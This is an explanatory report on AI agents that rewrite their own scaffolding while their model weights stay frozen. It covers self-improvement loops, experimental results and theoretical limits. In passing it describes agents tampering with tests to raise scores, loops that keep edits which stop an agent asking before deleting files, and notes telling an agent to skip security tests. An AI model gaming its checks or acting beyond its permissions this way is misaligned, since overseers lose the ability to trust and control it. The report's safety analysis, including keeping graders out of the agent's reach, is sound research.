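# Does freezing a model's weights limit the risks of agents that rewrite their own scaffolding?

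## The frozen part and the changeable parts of an agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained model to carry out a task over many steps, for example by reading files, running commands and checking the results. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Some agents can now edit the software around the model, including their own instructions, notes, tools and control code, while the model stays as its developer released it. How much such an agent can change depends on what the model does and what the surrounding software does.

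### From text predictor to agent

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as parameters that represent the strength of connections between nodes in a neural network. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers using examples. Afterwards, the developer saves them to a file and can stop changing them. Frozen weights are weights that no process changes while the agent runs or improves itself.

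Given a stretch of text, a language model only assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A small program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless other software stores the text and feeds it back in, which is why *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the model a "stateless inference engine". *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that a frozen model cannot by itself inspect a workspace, run a command or keep track of a long task.

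The scaffold is the software that sends the model a text containing the task, some instructions and a list of available commands. If the model's output contains a command in the agreed format, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until some rule ends the loop. Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness", and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula Agent = Model + Harness. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had a looser definition of a scaffold, which covered any way of organising calls to an AI system that helps it pursue goals.

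One example is a coding agent that fixes bugs in a web shop and keeps a notes file. Its scaffold has four parts that it might edit, roughly following Ren and colleagues' division.

The prompts are the instructions that go into every call to the model. At first they might be to fix the reported bug and change as few files as possible. After several bad patches, the agent might add an instruction to run the tests before it stops.

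The notes file is the agent's memory, text that it stores and later reads back into its input. Suppose the agent spends an afternoon on failing payment tests and then writes down that these tests fail unless the database is running. The next morning, the scaffold pastes the notes into the model's input, and the agent starts the database before running the tests. The model's weights are the same as the day before and contain nothing about this company's database.

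Tools are the programs that the agent can call. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, describe an agent that is stuck on a test which passes and fails at random. It writes a small script that runs the test in isolation, and in later rounds it can check patches that it previously had no way of checking. Keeping a tool can cost something up front. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, relay a trial on simulated office spreadsheets in which the coding agent Codex built its own lookup and summarising tools. Tool calls on the first task fell from 13 to 3, but the task took 55% longer and used 16% more tokens. The savings came from the second task onward, when the agent could reuse what it had built. (The trial's two sets of figures disagree about the cost of the first task, so the size of the saving is uncertain.)

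The workflow is the code that determines which model calls happen, in what order, and how their outputs combine. The shop's agent might begin with a single loop that ends when the model outputs "done". A rewritten workflow could add another model call to review the patch and end only after the tests pass.

Other authors define the scaffold differently. Wei and colleagues list seven functions of a scaffold, including an "execution infrastructure" of sandboxes (walled-off environments in which the agent's commands run), permissions, human approvals and logs. By this definition, much of what restrains an agent is in the same layer as its notes file. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* counts the choice of underlying model as part of the scaffold, so editing a settings file could replace one frozen model with another.

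Wei and colleagues also distinguish edits to text that the scaffold interprets, such as a new line in the notes file, from edits to the machinery. Rewriting the function that selects which notes to load changes the machinery, and so changes the effect of every note already in the file.

### What counts as self-modification

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues write a self-improving system as a pair, S = (W, C), where W stands for the frozen weights and C for the changeable scaffold. What the agent does depends on both. If x is everything in front of the agent at some moment, the chance that it takes action a is π(a | x; W, C). Self-modification is the step

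(W, C) → (W, C′),

where the agent brings about the change and C′ stays in force for later runs. Repeating the step gives a lineage C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on, with one W throughout. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a clean instance. The system runs a batch of tasks, groups the failures into patterns and calls the same model to propose small edits to the scaffold. It merges the edits that pass its checks and logs the rest. Both the weights and the evaluator (the test whose score decides which edits survive) stay fixed.

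The condition that C′ must last excludes the transient state that builds up during a task, such as the dialogue so far or an intermediate plan. Ren and colleagues set this state apart because the agent typically discards it when the task ends. Wei and colleagues do not count appending to a log under fixed rules as a revision of the scaffold, but learning a reusable procedure can count as one. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, likewise require that an update come from the agent's own experience and have a lasting effect on how it acts. They also ask for self-initiated exploration, but do not enforce this strictly because full autonomy is still more an aspiration than the norm.

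Weights and text are less distinct than the notation implies. Ren and colleagues observe that text in a model's input affects its computation somewhat like a temporary change of weights, lasting only while the model processes that text. A notes file puts the same text back at the start of every run, so the effect recurs for as long as the note exists, even though the weights file stays identical.

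Two other ways to improve an agent's results are easy to confuse with self-modification. One is sampling more answers from the same agent and keeping the best. The other is retraining, which changes W. Some systems retrain during use (test-time training), and *SIA* (2026) describes a design that updates the weights and the scaffold together.

| What happens | Weights | Scaffold | In the coding example |
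|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling more answers | W | C | The agent drafts twenty patches and keeps one that passes |
| Self-modification | W | C′ | The agent saves a new testing script for later bugs |
| Retraining | W′ | C | The developer trains the model on last month's accepted patches |
| Both together | W′ | C′ | The agent gets new scripts and a retrained model |

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that an auditor who checks only whether the weights changed will catch test-time training and miss every rewrite of the scaffold. They concede that the boundary of their own category is unclear. Writing a new unit test looks like ordinary reasoning about code, yet running it can work like acquiring a tool, and they have no principled way to say where one becomes the other. Asking whether the agent keeps the test for later runs settles some of these cases, but not those in which a tool built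 during a single long run is decisive for that run.

### Why developers leave the weights alone

Wei and colleagues give mostly practical reasons for editing the scaffold. Retraining costs money and produces another copy of the weights to store and serve, while a scaffold edit reuses the existing model. Many developers also have no access to the weights, because they use a proprietary model through an interface that takes in text and returns text. Programmers can read prompts, notes and code, compare them with earlier versions and restore those versions, whereas finding out why two versions of a model behave differently may take controlled experiments. Ren and colleagues likewise say that scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse. Holding the model fixed also lets researchers attribute any gain to the scaffold.

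Developers leave W unchanged mostly for reasons other than safety. A company that does so because it rents the model, for example, has not assessed what its agent might become.

The readability of scaffolds is the partial exception. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, argues that most of a model's reasoning happens in huge arrays of numbers that nobody yet knows how to interpret, while reasoning that passes through the scaffold can be read as text or code. This is a fair argument for steering change into C instead of W, but it depends on someone reading the scaffold, and an agent that revises itself every hour produces a lot to read. Restoring an old version also brings back yesterday's notes file but doesn't recall an email the agent has sent since.

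The idea of a machine that improves itself is much older than today's self-modifying agents. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" that might follow once machines could design more capable successors. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO edited its own problem-solving rules, though it relied heavily on its user to remove bad ones. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. No part of it is frozen, so its safeguard is the required proof. Today's agents instead leave the model's weights alone and accept a change because it scored well on a test. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, works this way.

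"Recursive self-improvement" has meanwhile become a name for at least three processes:

- **Scaffold-level:** better software around the same model makes the agent more capable, including at improving that software.
- **Research-level:** AI speeds up the work of designing and training the next model, within the limits of computing power, data and time for experiments.
- **Model-internal:** a system understands its own network well enough to redesign it.

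Freezing the weights rules out the model-internal kind by definition but does not affect the scaffold-level kind. It is easy to overestimate how much freezing limits the research-level kind, because an agent with frozen weights can still help train a successor.

### Three claims and three meanings of "bound"

The belief that frozen weights make a self-modifying agent safer bundles together claims about capability, goals and oversight, and each needs its own evidence.

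The capability claim is that rewriting C can improve an agent only to a limited extent while W stays fixed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare the agent to a craftsman whose hands stay the same while the workshop improves. Sharper tools extend what the hands can do, but rearranging the workshop doesn't make the hands more dexterous. The analogy is persuasive, but it leaves open how much of a craftsman's output comes from the workshop.

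Training leaves lasting tendencies in W, but the shop's agent also acts on its notes. If one of them comes to read "skip the slow security tests, they hold up releases", the agent will start working towards something its developer never asked for, even with W frozen. This contradicts the goals claim that an agent with fixed weights goes on pursuing whatever its developer trained it to pursue.

The oversight claim is that people can still see what the agent does, stop it, and trust the checks they have placed on it. This depends more on where those checks are kept than on whether the weights are frozen. Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, so that an optimiser cannot pass its tests by altering them. Freezing the weights does not remove the need for this precaution.

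The claim that a freeze "bounds" an agent is also ambiguous. It may mean that there is an eventual ceiling, a best performance that no scaffold built around this model could exceed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume such a ceiling and state that they have not proved it exists. Even if it does, it offers little reassurance unless we know where it is, since it could be well above the level at which the agent becomes dangerous.

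"Bound" may also mean that the agent behaves predictably below the ceiling. Suppose that no scaffold could enable the shop's agent to solve more than 80% of its bugs. The agent might solve 30% for six weeks, write one good debugging tool, and solve 55% the week after. It would stay below the ceiling throughout, but nobody could have used the ceiling to predict the jump. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues hypothesise that frozen weights guarantee the ceiling but not steady behaviour below it. They have specified an experiment to test this with one fixed model and a series of increasingly capable scaffolds, but have not run it.

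A safety assessment may no longer apply after an agent's scaffolding changes, even if its weights are frozen. A developer who tested (W, C) in March and runs (W, C′) in April can rely on the March results only if the edits did not affect the tested behaviour, and there is reason to doubt that this is generally the case. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a study by Yin and colleagues of 750 tasks for agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. It also cites Rosser and Foerster, who searched for scaffolds that would make groups of agents safer and report an improvement of 79.4%. Scaffold changes can therefore improve safety too, but in either case a record showing that W has not changed since March is not enough to establish that the March results still apply.

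## How an agent rewrites and selects its own scaffold

Between the March test and the April run, some process wrote C′ and put it in the place of C. In most current systems this process is a loop. The system runs the agent on tasks that it can grade, shows a model where the agent failed, has the model edit the scaffold, and keeps the edit if the new agent scores well enough. In outline:

```
archive ← {starting scaffold}
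repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent ← choose(archive)
    traces ← run(W, parent, tasks)
    edit   ← propose(parent, traces)
    child  ← apply(edit, parent)
    if child still works:
        score ← evaluate(W, child, tasks)
        if keep(child, score): add child to archive
return the best scaffold in archive
```

The simplest systems keep an archive of one, so that each accepted child replaces its parent.

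### What each step does and how it fails

The loop starts by running the current agent on a set of tasks and recording every message, tool call and test verdict in traces. A trace shows that a run failed, but often not why. For example, two of the web shop agent's runs might time out, one because the database was down and the other because the agent kept rereading the same file. These failures need different edits. *Self-Harness* therefore groups two failures only if they match in what the test rejected, what the agent did to bring that about, and how directly its behaviour caused the failure. Summaries tend to lose this kind of detail. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested how the evidence given to a model affected the scaffolds it rewrote for a text classification task. The median scaffold reached 34.6% accuracy when the model was given earlier code and scores, 34.9% when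 it was also given written summaries, and 50.0% when it could read the raw traces.

The proposal step takes the parent's code and this evidence and returns an edit, which may have little to do with the failure that prompted it. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tests this on public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which usually picks at random the failed task it shows to the editing model. If seeing a failure helps the model fix it, edits should repair that failure more often than the parent's other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the failure shown, when about 16 would be expected by chance. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. The edits could still be useful, since a good general fix would repair all failures equally. Feedback can also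 help in other settings. In a controlled experiment with the small model Qwen3-4B, showing the actual failure raised the repair rate by 20 percentage points over showing a different failure of the same category.

Applying the edit produces a new agent, which may not run at all. An agent that breaks its own file editor can't repair the damage, because it needs the editor to do so. An edit can also have no effect because the new code never runs, yet the agent can still score well by chance. Shah and Kathrotia therefore accept an edit only if the modified code ran during the evaluation.

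The new agent's score is noisy, because the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. By one estimate, the noise in the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores on one benchmark was up to about 3.3 percentage points (one standard deviation), while the average edit changed the score by 1.1 points. Some researchers respond by requiring statistical evidence for each modification, and others let the evaluator evolve together with the agents, according to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). Some agents also raise their scores by tampering with the tests, which a later section covers.

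The keep step determines which agents can become parents. Accepting only immediate improvements discards changes that would have led to later gains, while accepting everything lets damage accumulate. The total score also hides how much an edit changes which tasks the agent can solve. One analysis found that a typical edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6 others.

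### From STOP to the Darwin Gödel Machine

An early version of the loop with a modern language model was a program that improved programs. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short "improver" that takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks a model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is itself a piece of code, so they ran it on itself:

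I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here L is the frozen language model, I_t is the improver after t rounds, and û scores an improver by how well it improves solutions to a set of other tasks. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use search methods such as beam search and genetic algorithms.

The test task was a puzzle in which a program must infer a hidden rule from partly wrong labels. Average performance rose over the rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so the loop needs a model that is already fairly good at editing code. One improver that GPT-4 evolved on this puzzle also did better than the original on five other tasks. The gains ranged from large (21.2% to 75.1% on a logic problem) to slight (20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem). Zelikman and colleagues did not call this full recursive self-improvement, because the model stayed the same.

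*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to a whole coding agent. The first agent has two tools, a command line and an editor that can only view or replace entire files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from its archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's log of a failed task, including the results of tests hidden from the agent, and proposes one general improvement as a feature request. The parent then implements the request in its own code, which creates a child. Every child that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

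The score has its main effect on the choice of parents. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and the system draws parents in proportion to their weights. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets 0.5. One that solves 20% gets about 0.05, which is also what the 50% agent gets once it has nine working children. Weak agents therefore stay in play, and a line of descent can pass through bad versions on its way to a good one. The ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, include two such dips.

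The researchers ran 80 iterations on SWE-bench and 80 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions with parts of the method removed. Each score is the share of tasks that the best agent solved in the subsets used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
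| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The version without an archive proposed edits in the same way as the full system but made almost no progress, so most of the gain depended on which agents the system kept and built on. Among other changes, the agent learned to view and replace parts of files and to have a model pick the best of several attempts at a task. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

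### Who writes the edit

A stronger model can edit the scaffold of a weaker one. In Meta-Harness, the coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, writes scaffolds for other models whose weights stay frozen. The system stores the code, scores and traces of every earlier candidate in a folder, which the agent searches with ordinary file commands. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per iteration. The agent chooses which earlier candidates to build on, without a fixed rule. On text classification, the best scaffold reached 48.6% accuracy, against 40.9% for the best one designed by hand. On competition mathematics, a single scaffold raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models that were not used in the search.

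Meta-Harness fits the definition of self-modification only loosely, because one agent rewrites another's scaffold. Freezing the weights of the model inside the scaffold therefore doesn't limit the skill of the agent that edits the scaffold. Lee and colleagues expect their method to improve automatically as coding agents improve, and they think it only became practical around early 2026.

In Self-Harness, the same frozen model does both jobs. The model proposes several different edits in parallel, each aimed at one pattern of failure, and the system tests each candidate on two sets of tasks. The traces behind the proposals come from the first set, and the model never sees the second. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, the system accepts an edit only when

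Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0 and max(Δ₁, Δ₂) > 0.

It therefore rejects an edit that gains ten passes on one set and loses one on the other.

The experiments used three models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. These are the pass rates on the second set, which the paper calls "held-out":

| Model | Starting scaffold | Final scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% | 61.9% |
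| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% | 57.1% |

These gains are large but rest on few tasks. The percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted twice each, which would mean MiniMax rose from 17 passes to 26 out of 42. The tasks are also not strictly held out, because the acceptance rule used them to choose the edits. Rejecting any edit that lowers the score on this set tends to raise the final score on it, partly by selecting lucky runs. The same pattern appeared on two other benchmarks, where gains on the second set ranged from 1.5 points (GLM-5 fixing software bugs) to 36.7 points (GLM-5 working across several simulated apps).

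### One accepted edit

The final MiniMax scaffold contains three accepted edits. One of them deals with runs in which the agent got stuck in long series of tool calls without producing anything. The starting scaffold had a setting for such cases, but it was switched off. MiniMax proposed this change:

```
-  "enabled": False,
+  "enabled": True,

-  "max_total_tool_messages": None,
+  "max_total_tool_messages": 50,

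-  "instruction": None,
+  "instruction": "You appear to be stuck in a tool loop. ..."
```

One accepted edit makes the scaffold insert text into the model's input after 50 tool messages, telling it to stop repeating a failed approach, sum up the evidence it has, choose the smallest remaining step, and run one targeted check. Another accepted edit changed the opening instruction, which used to tell the agent to look for the smallest relevant place to make a change. It now tells the agent to work out which output file the task requires and create a first version early.

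One of the benchmark's tasks is to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file. With the starting scaffold, the agent explored the dataset at length and finished without writing the file. With the edited scaffold, it found the relevant part of the data, computed the count, wrote the file and read it back to check. MiniMax could evidently do the counting before the edits, which changed when it stopped exploring and what it treated as finished. Together, the three edits raised its overall pass rate from 42.2% to 53.9%.

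An engineer could read this change in a minute and undo it just as quickly. Self-Harness makes oversight easier by limiting the model to small edits of declared settings and logging a reason for each. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Meta-Harness allow much broader rewrites.

### Improvers that can edit themselves

The improver is the part of the system that proposes changes. If it is fixed, the same program makes every edit, however good the resulting agents become. If it can be edited, an accepted change can alter how the system makes later changes, which is why people worry about runaway improvement.

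The Darwin Gödel Machine lies in between. The agent uses the same tools to solve tasks and to edit itself, so a better file editor helps with both. But the agent doesn't change the researchers' procedures for diagnosis by o1, choosing parents and evaluation. When the starting agent made every edit, the system reached 39.0% on SWE-bench instead of 50.0%, which Zhang and colleagues took as evidence that improvements build on each other. He found no sign in the logs that better agents make better edits; if anything, edits to stronger parents brought slightly smaller gains. The difference was clearer in how often edits broke the agent. When agents edited themselves, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, against 32.5% when the starting agent made the edits. Self-editing may have helped mainly by giving the system more working agents to select from.

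The best evidence for an editable improver comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*. They put the part that solves tasks and the part that makes edits into one program, so the agent can rewrite both. They let these agents evolve on two jobs: predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing reward functions for a simulated robot. Then they froze the evolved improver and gave it 50 attempts to build an agent for an unfamiliar job, which was to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Their measure, imp@50, is the gain in test score from the first agent to the best one built within those attempts.

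The original improver had a median gain of 0.0 over five runs, and the evolved improver had one of 0.630. When the researchers moved the evolved improver to the new job without the evolved task-solving part, the gain was still 0.620, so nearly all of the benefit came from the improver. Its additions to itself included a log of scores by generation and a file of notes. One note describes generation 55 as the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, and contains a plan to combine its critical reasoning with the better balance of generation 64.

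This shows a real head start, but some of it reflects a very low starting point. The first grading agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, and an improver that fixes the format gets credit for everything the model could already do. The advantage also shrank with time. After both versions had edited themselves for 200 iterations, the one that began with the evolved agents reached 0.640 and the one that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the Polyglot subset, the new system reached 34.0%, compared with 38.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, the agent also could not change the evaluation or how parents were chosen, although a preliminary trial let the system change how it chooses parents.

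There is decent evidence that an editable improver makes faster early progress on unfamiliar work, but little evidence so far that its rate of improvement keeps rising.

### Selection without task scores

Running every candidate on dozens of tasks accounts for much of the cost of these loops. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) removes this step. In its system, ELITE, the model reads the agent's source code and names seven limitations, each with a proposed remedy. It implements each remedy separately, starting from the same parent. Then it compares the resulting programs, works out which changes are compatible, and writes one new agent that combines them. In one case, it merged a change that let the agent read a command's complete output with another that reported whether the command had succeeded.

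The new agent replaces its parent if it passes a set of fixed checks, such as whether the code compiles and tool calls work. Benchmark results don't affect the decision. In one ten-generation run that the researchers examined closely, five new agents replaced their parents.

The researchers then measured performance on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE raised the share solved from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor that scores an agent by how well its descendants do, reached 88.3%. Unlike ELITE, both had used results on those 60 tasks to guide their search. An ELITE run took about 5 hours and cost about $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

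Scores are still useful for selection. One variant tested the seven candidates on 30 of the tasks and kept the best one. In a single run, the agent it kept solved 91.7% of the 60 tasks, though it did worse than ELITE's agent on two other benchmarks. Without the fixed checks, the final agents solved 59.4%, slightly less than the agent they started from.

ELITE still selects, but it uses the frozen model's own judgement of which code would make a better agent instead of a test score. This weakens one possible safeguard. In an ordinary loop, a developer who controls the evaluator can influence which edits survive by adding safety tests to it. ELITE has no task evaluator, so the developer would have to add those tests to the fixed checks or review the code. The developer would also have less time to review each modification, since ELITE attempted about 16 an hour, compared with about one every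 two hours for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Optimisation without training

Training and scaffold search have the same mathematical form. Let R(W, C) be the average score of an agent with weights W and scaffold C. Training looks for weights that raise R. The loop in this section holds W fixed and looks for

C* = argmax_C R(W, C),

which is essentially how Lee and colleagues state the aim of Meta-Harness. In both cases the score belongs to the agent as a whole. The search can even take the model out of the task. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a system in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote scaffolds whose code chose the actions directly, without any call to a language model.

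Selection can raise an agent's score even when the edits are no better than random. A simulation of the Darwin Gödel Machine used edits whose average effect was zero, with the variation, noise and breakage measured in the real runs. Some edits helped and others hurt, and the system's own rules decided which agents to build on. The median best score was 51% in the simulated runs, and the real system reached 50%. Without an archive, the simulation gave 24% and the real run 23%. The simulation's settings came from the same logs, so the match shows that selection could have produced the whole rise but doesn't prove that it did.

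An agent can therefore move a long way towards whatever its evaluator rewards without any change to its weights and without anyone intending the particular edits. Properties that the evaluator does not measure can change along the way, and Zhang and colleagues warned in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper that such a loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. Suppose an edit helps the web shop's agent pass two more tests but also stops it from asking before it deletes files. The loop will keep that edit unless one of the tests covers deletion.

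## What a fixed model can reach in principle

A search over scaffolds can only find what the model can do with some scaffold. The theory of computation suggests that frozen weights don't make most tasks impossible, at least if we ignore how much computation the tasks require. If frozen weights did make most tasks impossible regardless of the surrounding software, the search would soon stop finding improvements, and freezing would be a strong safeguard.

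### A frozen model as a universal computer

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite list of rules and reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any computer program written on the tape. A language model that reads an input of limited length and keeps nothing afterwards is not universal. Schuurmans (2023) showed in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that adding an external memory can make a language model universal without changing its weights.

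Schuurmans used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, as the processor of a simple computer. The memory stores text under names. In each cycle, the surrounding code fetches the prompt stored under "op", fills in the values that the prompt refers to, and sends it to the model. The code then searches the output for assignments, stores the new values and starts again, until "op" contains "halt". Ordinary code could do all the computing by itself, which would make the result trivial, so Schuurmans restricted the surrounding code to simple text matching and counting, which aren't enough for universal computation.

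The system simulates a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. For instance, if the machine reads a 0 in state A, it writes a 0, moves one cell to the right and switches to state B. Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each state and tested all 29 versions that the model could ever receive. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, was set to zero. The model gave the right output in all 29 cases, and if every possible step is right, a computation of any length is right too. A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), shows that a language model can simulate a universal Turing machine without external memory if it can keep extending its own output without limit.

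Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result about prompts in *Ask, and it shall be given*. They designed a single transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The prompt contains a program made of small instructions, such as moving left on a tape or jumping to another instruction if a cell holds a 1. The transformer runs the program by writing out each step as text. A job that takes a Turing machine t steps takes this transformer on the order of t log t steps, so little efficiency is lost. But Qiu and colleagues constructed the network for this purpose and assumed exact arithmetic, so their proof doesn't show that a trained model has a suitable prompt for every function.

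Freezing the weights therefore does not limit what an agent could compute, given enough time and memory. This was already clear for the web shop's agent, because it can run Python.

### The cost of a program and the search for it

In Schuurmans's construction, the model contributes 29 look-ups, so a 29-row table that nobody would consider dangerous could replace it. The program on the tape supplies all of the skill. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that even one untrained attention layer with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions, given a suitable soft prompt (a sequence of vectors used in place of text). If an untrained network can be universal in this sense, then we learn very little about a trained model's capability from knowing that it is universal.

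It also doesn't account for running time. Schuurmans's system calls the model once for every step of the Turing machine. At one call per second, a program of a billion steps would take almost 32 years, while an ordinary processor performs a billion simple operations in about a second.

Someone also has to find the program, and *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how difficult this is for prompts made of ordinary text. Given a transformer, a set of questions with their answers, and a limit on prompt length, deciding whether any prompt brings the error below a given level is NP-complete, and finding the best prompt is NP-hard. No known method solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. The result holds even for a single question and answer. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a transformer and a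 task, so that a suitable prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

This describes the worst case. A self-modifying agent needs only a better scaffold, not the best one, and the loops described earlier found many better ones. But the existence of a powerful scaffold is not evidence that an agent will find it, and the model's weights strongly affect what the agent finds. In the STOP experiments, for example, repeated self-editing helped GPT-4 and hurt GPT-3.5.

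### What a prompt cannot change

There are also limits on what a prompt can make a fixed transformer do. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived one from the attention step, which sets how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes the current one. If token j has the score s_j, its share of the attention is

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k).

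Text placed in front of the task adds terms to the sum in the denominator. This shrinks every task token's share of attention by the same factor, so the ratio between any two shares, exp(s_j − s_k), stays the same. Suppose a bug report's error message gets 60% of the attention and its file name gets 20%. If added instructions take up half of the attention, those shares fall to 30% and 10%, which is still three to one. According to *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prompting can therefore bias an attention layer's output, but unlike retraining, it can't change how attention is divided among the task's tokens.

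The calculation is exact for one layer with fixed inputs. In a deep network, the prompt also alters what later layers receive, which can change their attention patterns. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that adding prefixes significantly changed language models' attention patterns, and that longer prefixes changed them more. The models still performed badly, so rigid attention may not be why this method often disappoints. A survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), describes a later proof that a frozen transformer with suitable prefixes can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function. However, those prefixes are vectors, and an agent that edits its own instructions can only write text.

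Yu and colleagues proved stricter limits for text prompts, partly by counting. There are more possible long answers than short prompts, so for any given model and question, there are some answers that no short prompt can produce. Very long prompts are limited too, because the model tends to give the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token. Yu and colleagues see no conflict with Qiu and colleagues' universality proof, which uses a specially built transformer and lets it write out its working before it answers.

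Training also limits what a fixed model can reach. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a model that learned to predict the flips of coins with every possible bias. Suppose its new task uses only coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time. An ideal predictor would start with these two possibilities and quickly settle on one. No series of example flips can make the model start with just those two, because more flips only narrow its estimate towards a single value. In the experiments, soft prompts improved the predictions but never made them ideal, whereas changing the weights gives more freedom to adapt.

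An agent can get around this by writing ten lines of code that count the flips and calculate the ideal prediction. The limits on prompting apply to the work that the scaffold leaves to the model, and a scaffold can give much of the work to ordinary programs instead. These limits matter most for tasks that nobody knows how to write as a program, such as judging whether a customer's complaint is sincere.

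### Reliability over many steps

Schuurmans could check every prompt in advance because there were only 29. Even so, Schuurmans reports that some other models failed, that the prompts took effort to design, and that the model couldn't reliably handle if-then-else instructions. An agent working on real tasks constantly meets new inputs, so it will make some mistakes, and these accumulate over a long task.

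Suppose that a task has 500 steps, that every step must be right, and that the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Its chance of finishing is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Now add a checker that notices mistakes and lets the agent retry a step once. If p is the chance of a mistake on the first try, c is the share of mistakes that the checker notices, and r is the chance that the retry fails too, then a mistake survives with probability

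f = p × (1 − c(1 − r)),

and the agent completes the task with probability (1 − f)^500. The table assumes p = 1% and a checker that never rejects correct work.

| Checker | Chance that a retry fails | Mistakes that survive, per step | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% | 0.7% |
| Notices every mistake | 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 95% |
| Notices every mistake | 50% | 0.5% | 8% |
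| Notices 90% of mistakes | 1% (independent) | 0.109% | 58% |

With the same model, adding a perfect checker and one independent retry per step raises the chance of success from near zero to near certainty. Most of that gain disappears if half of the failures repeat on the retry. If the repeated failures come from something the model can't do at all, success stays at about 8% however many times the agent retries.

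Independent attempts are hard to get from one frozen model. At temperature zero, the same prompt should give the same output, including any mistakes. A higher temperature varies the output, but the model's gaps in knowledge remain. The scaffold can make retries more useful by changing something between attempts, such as the instructions, the available tools or how it divides the task. A self-modifying agent could discover such a change and go from failing at a long task to completing it almost every time. How much it can improve depends on the quality of its checkers and on how often its failures repeat.

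### The argument for an eventual ceiling

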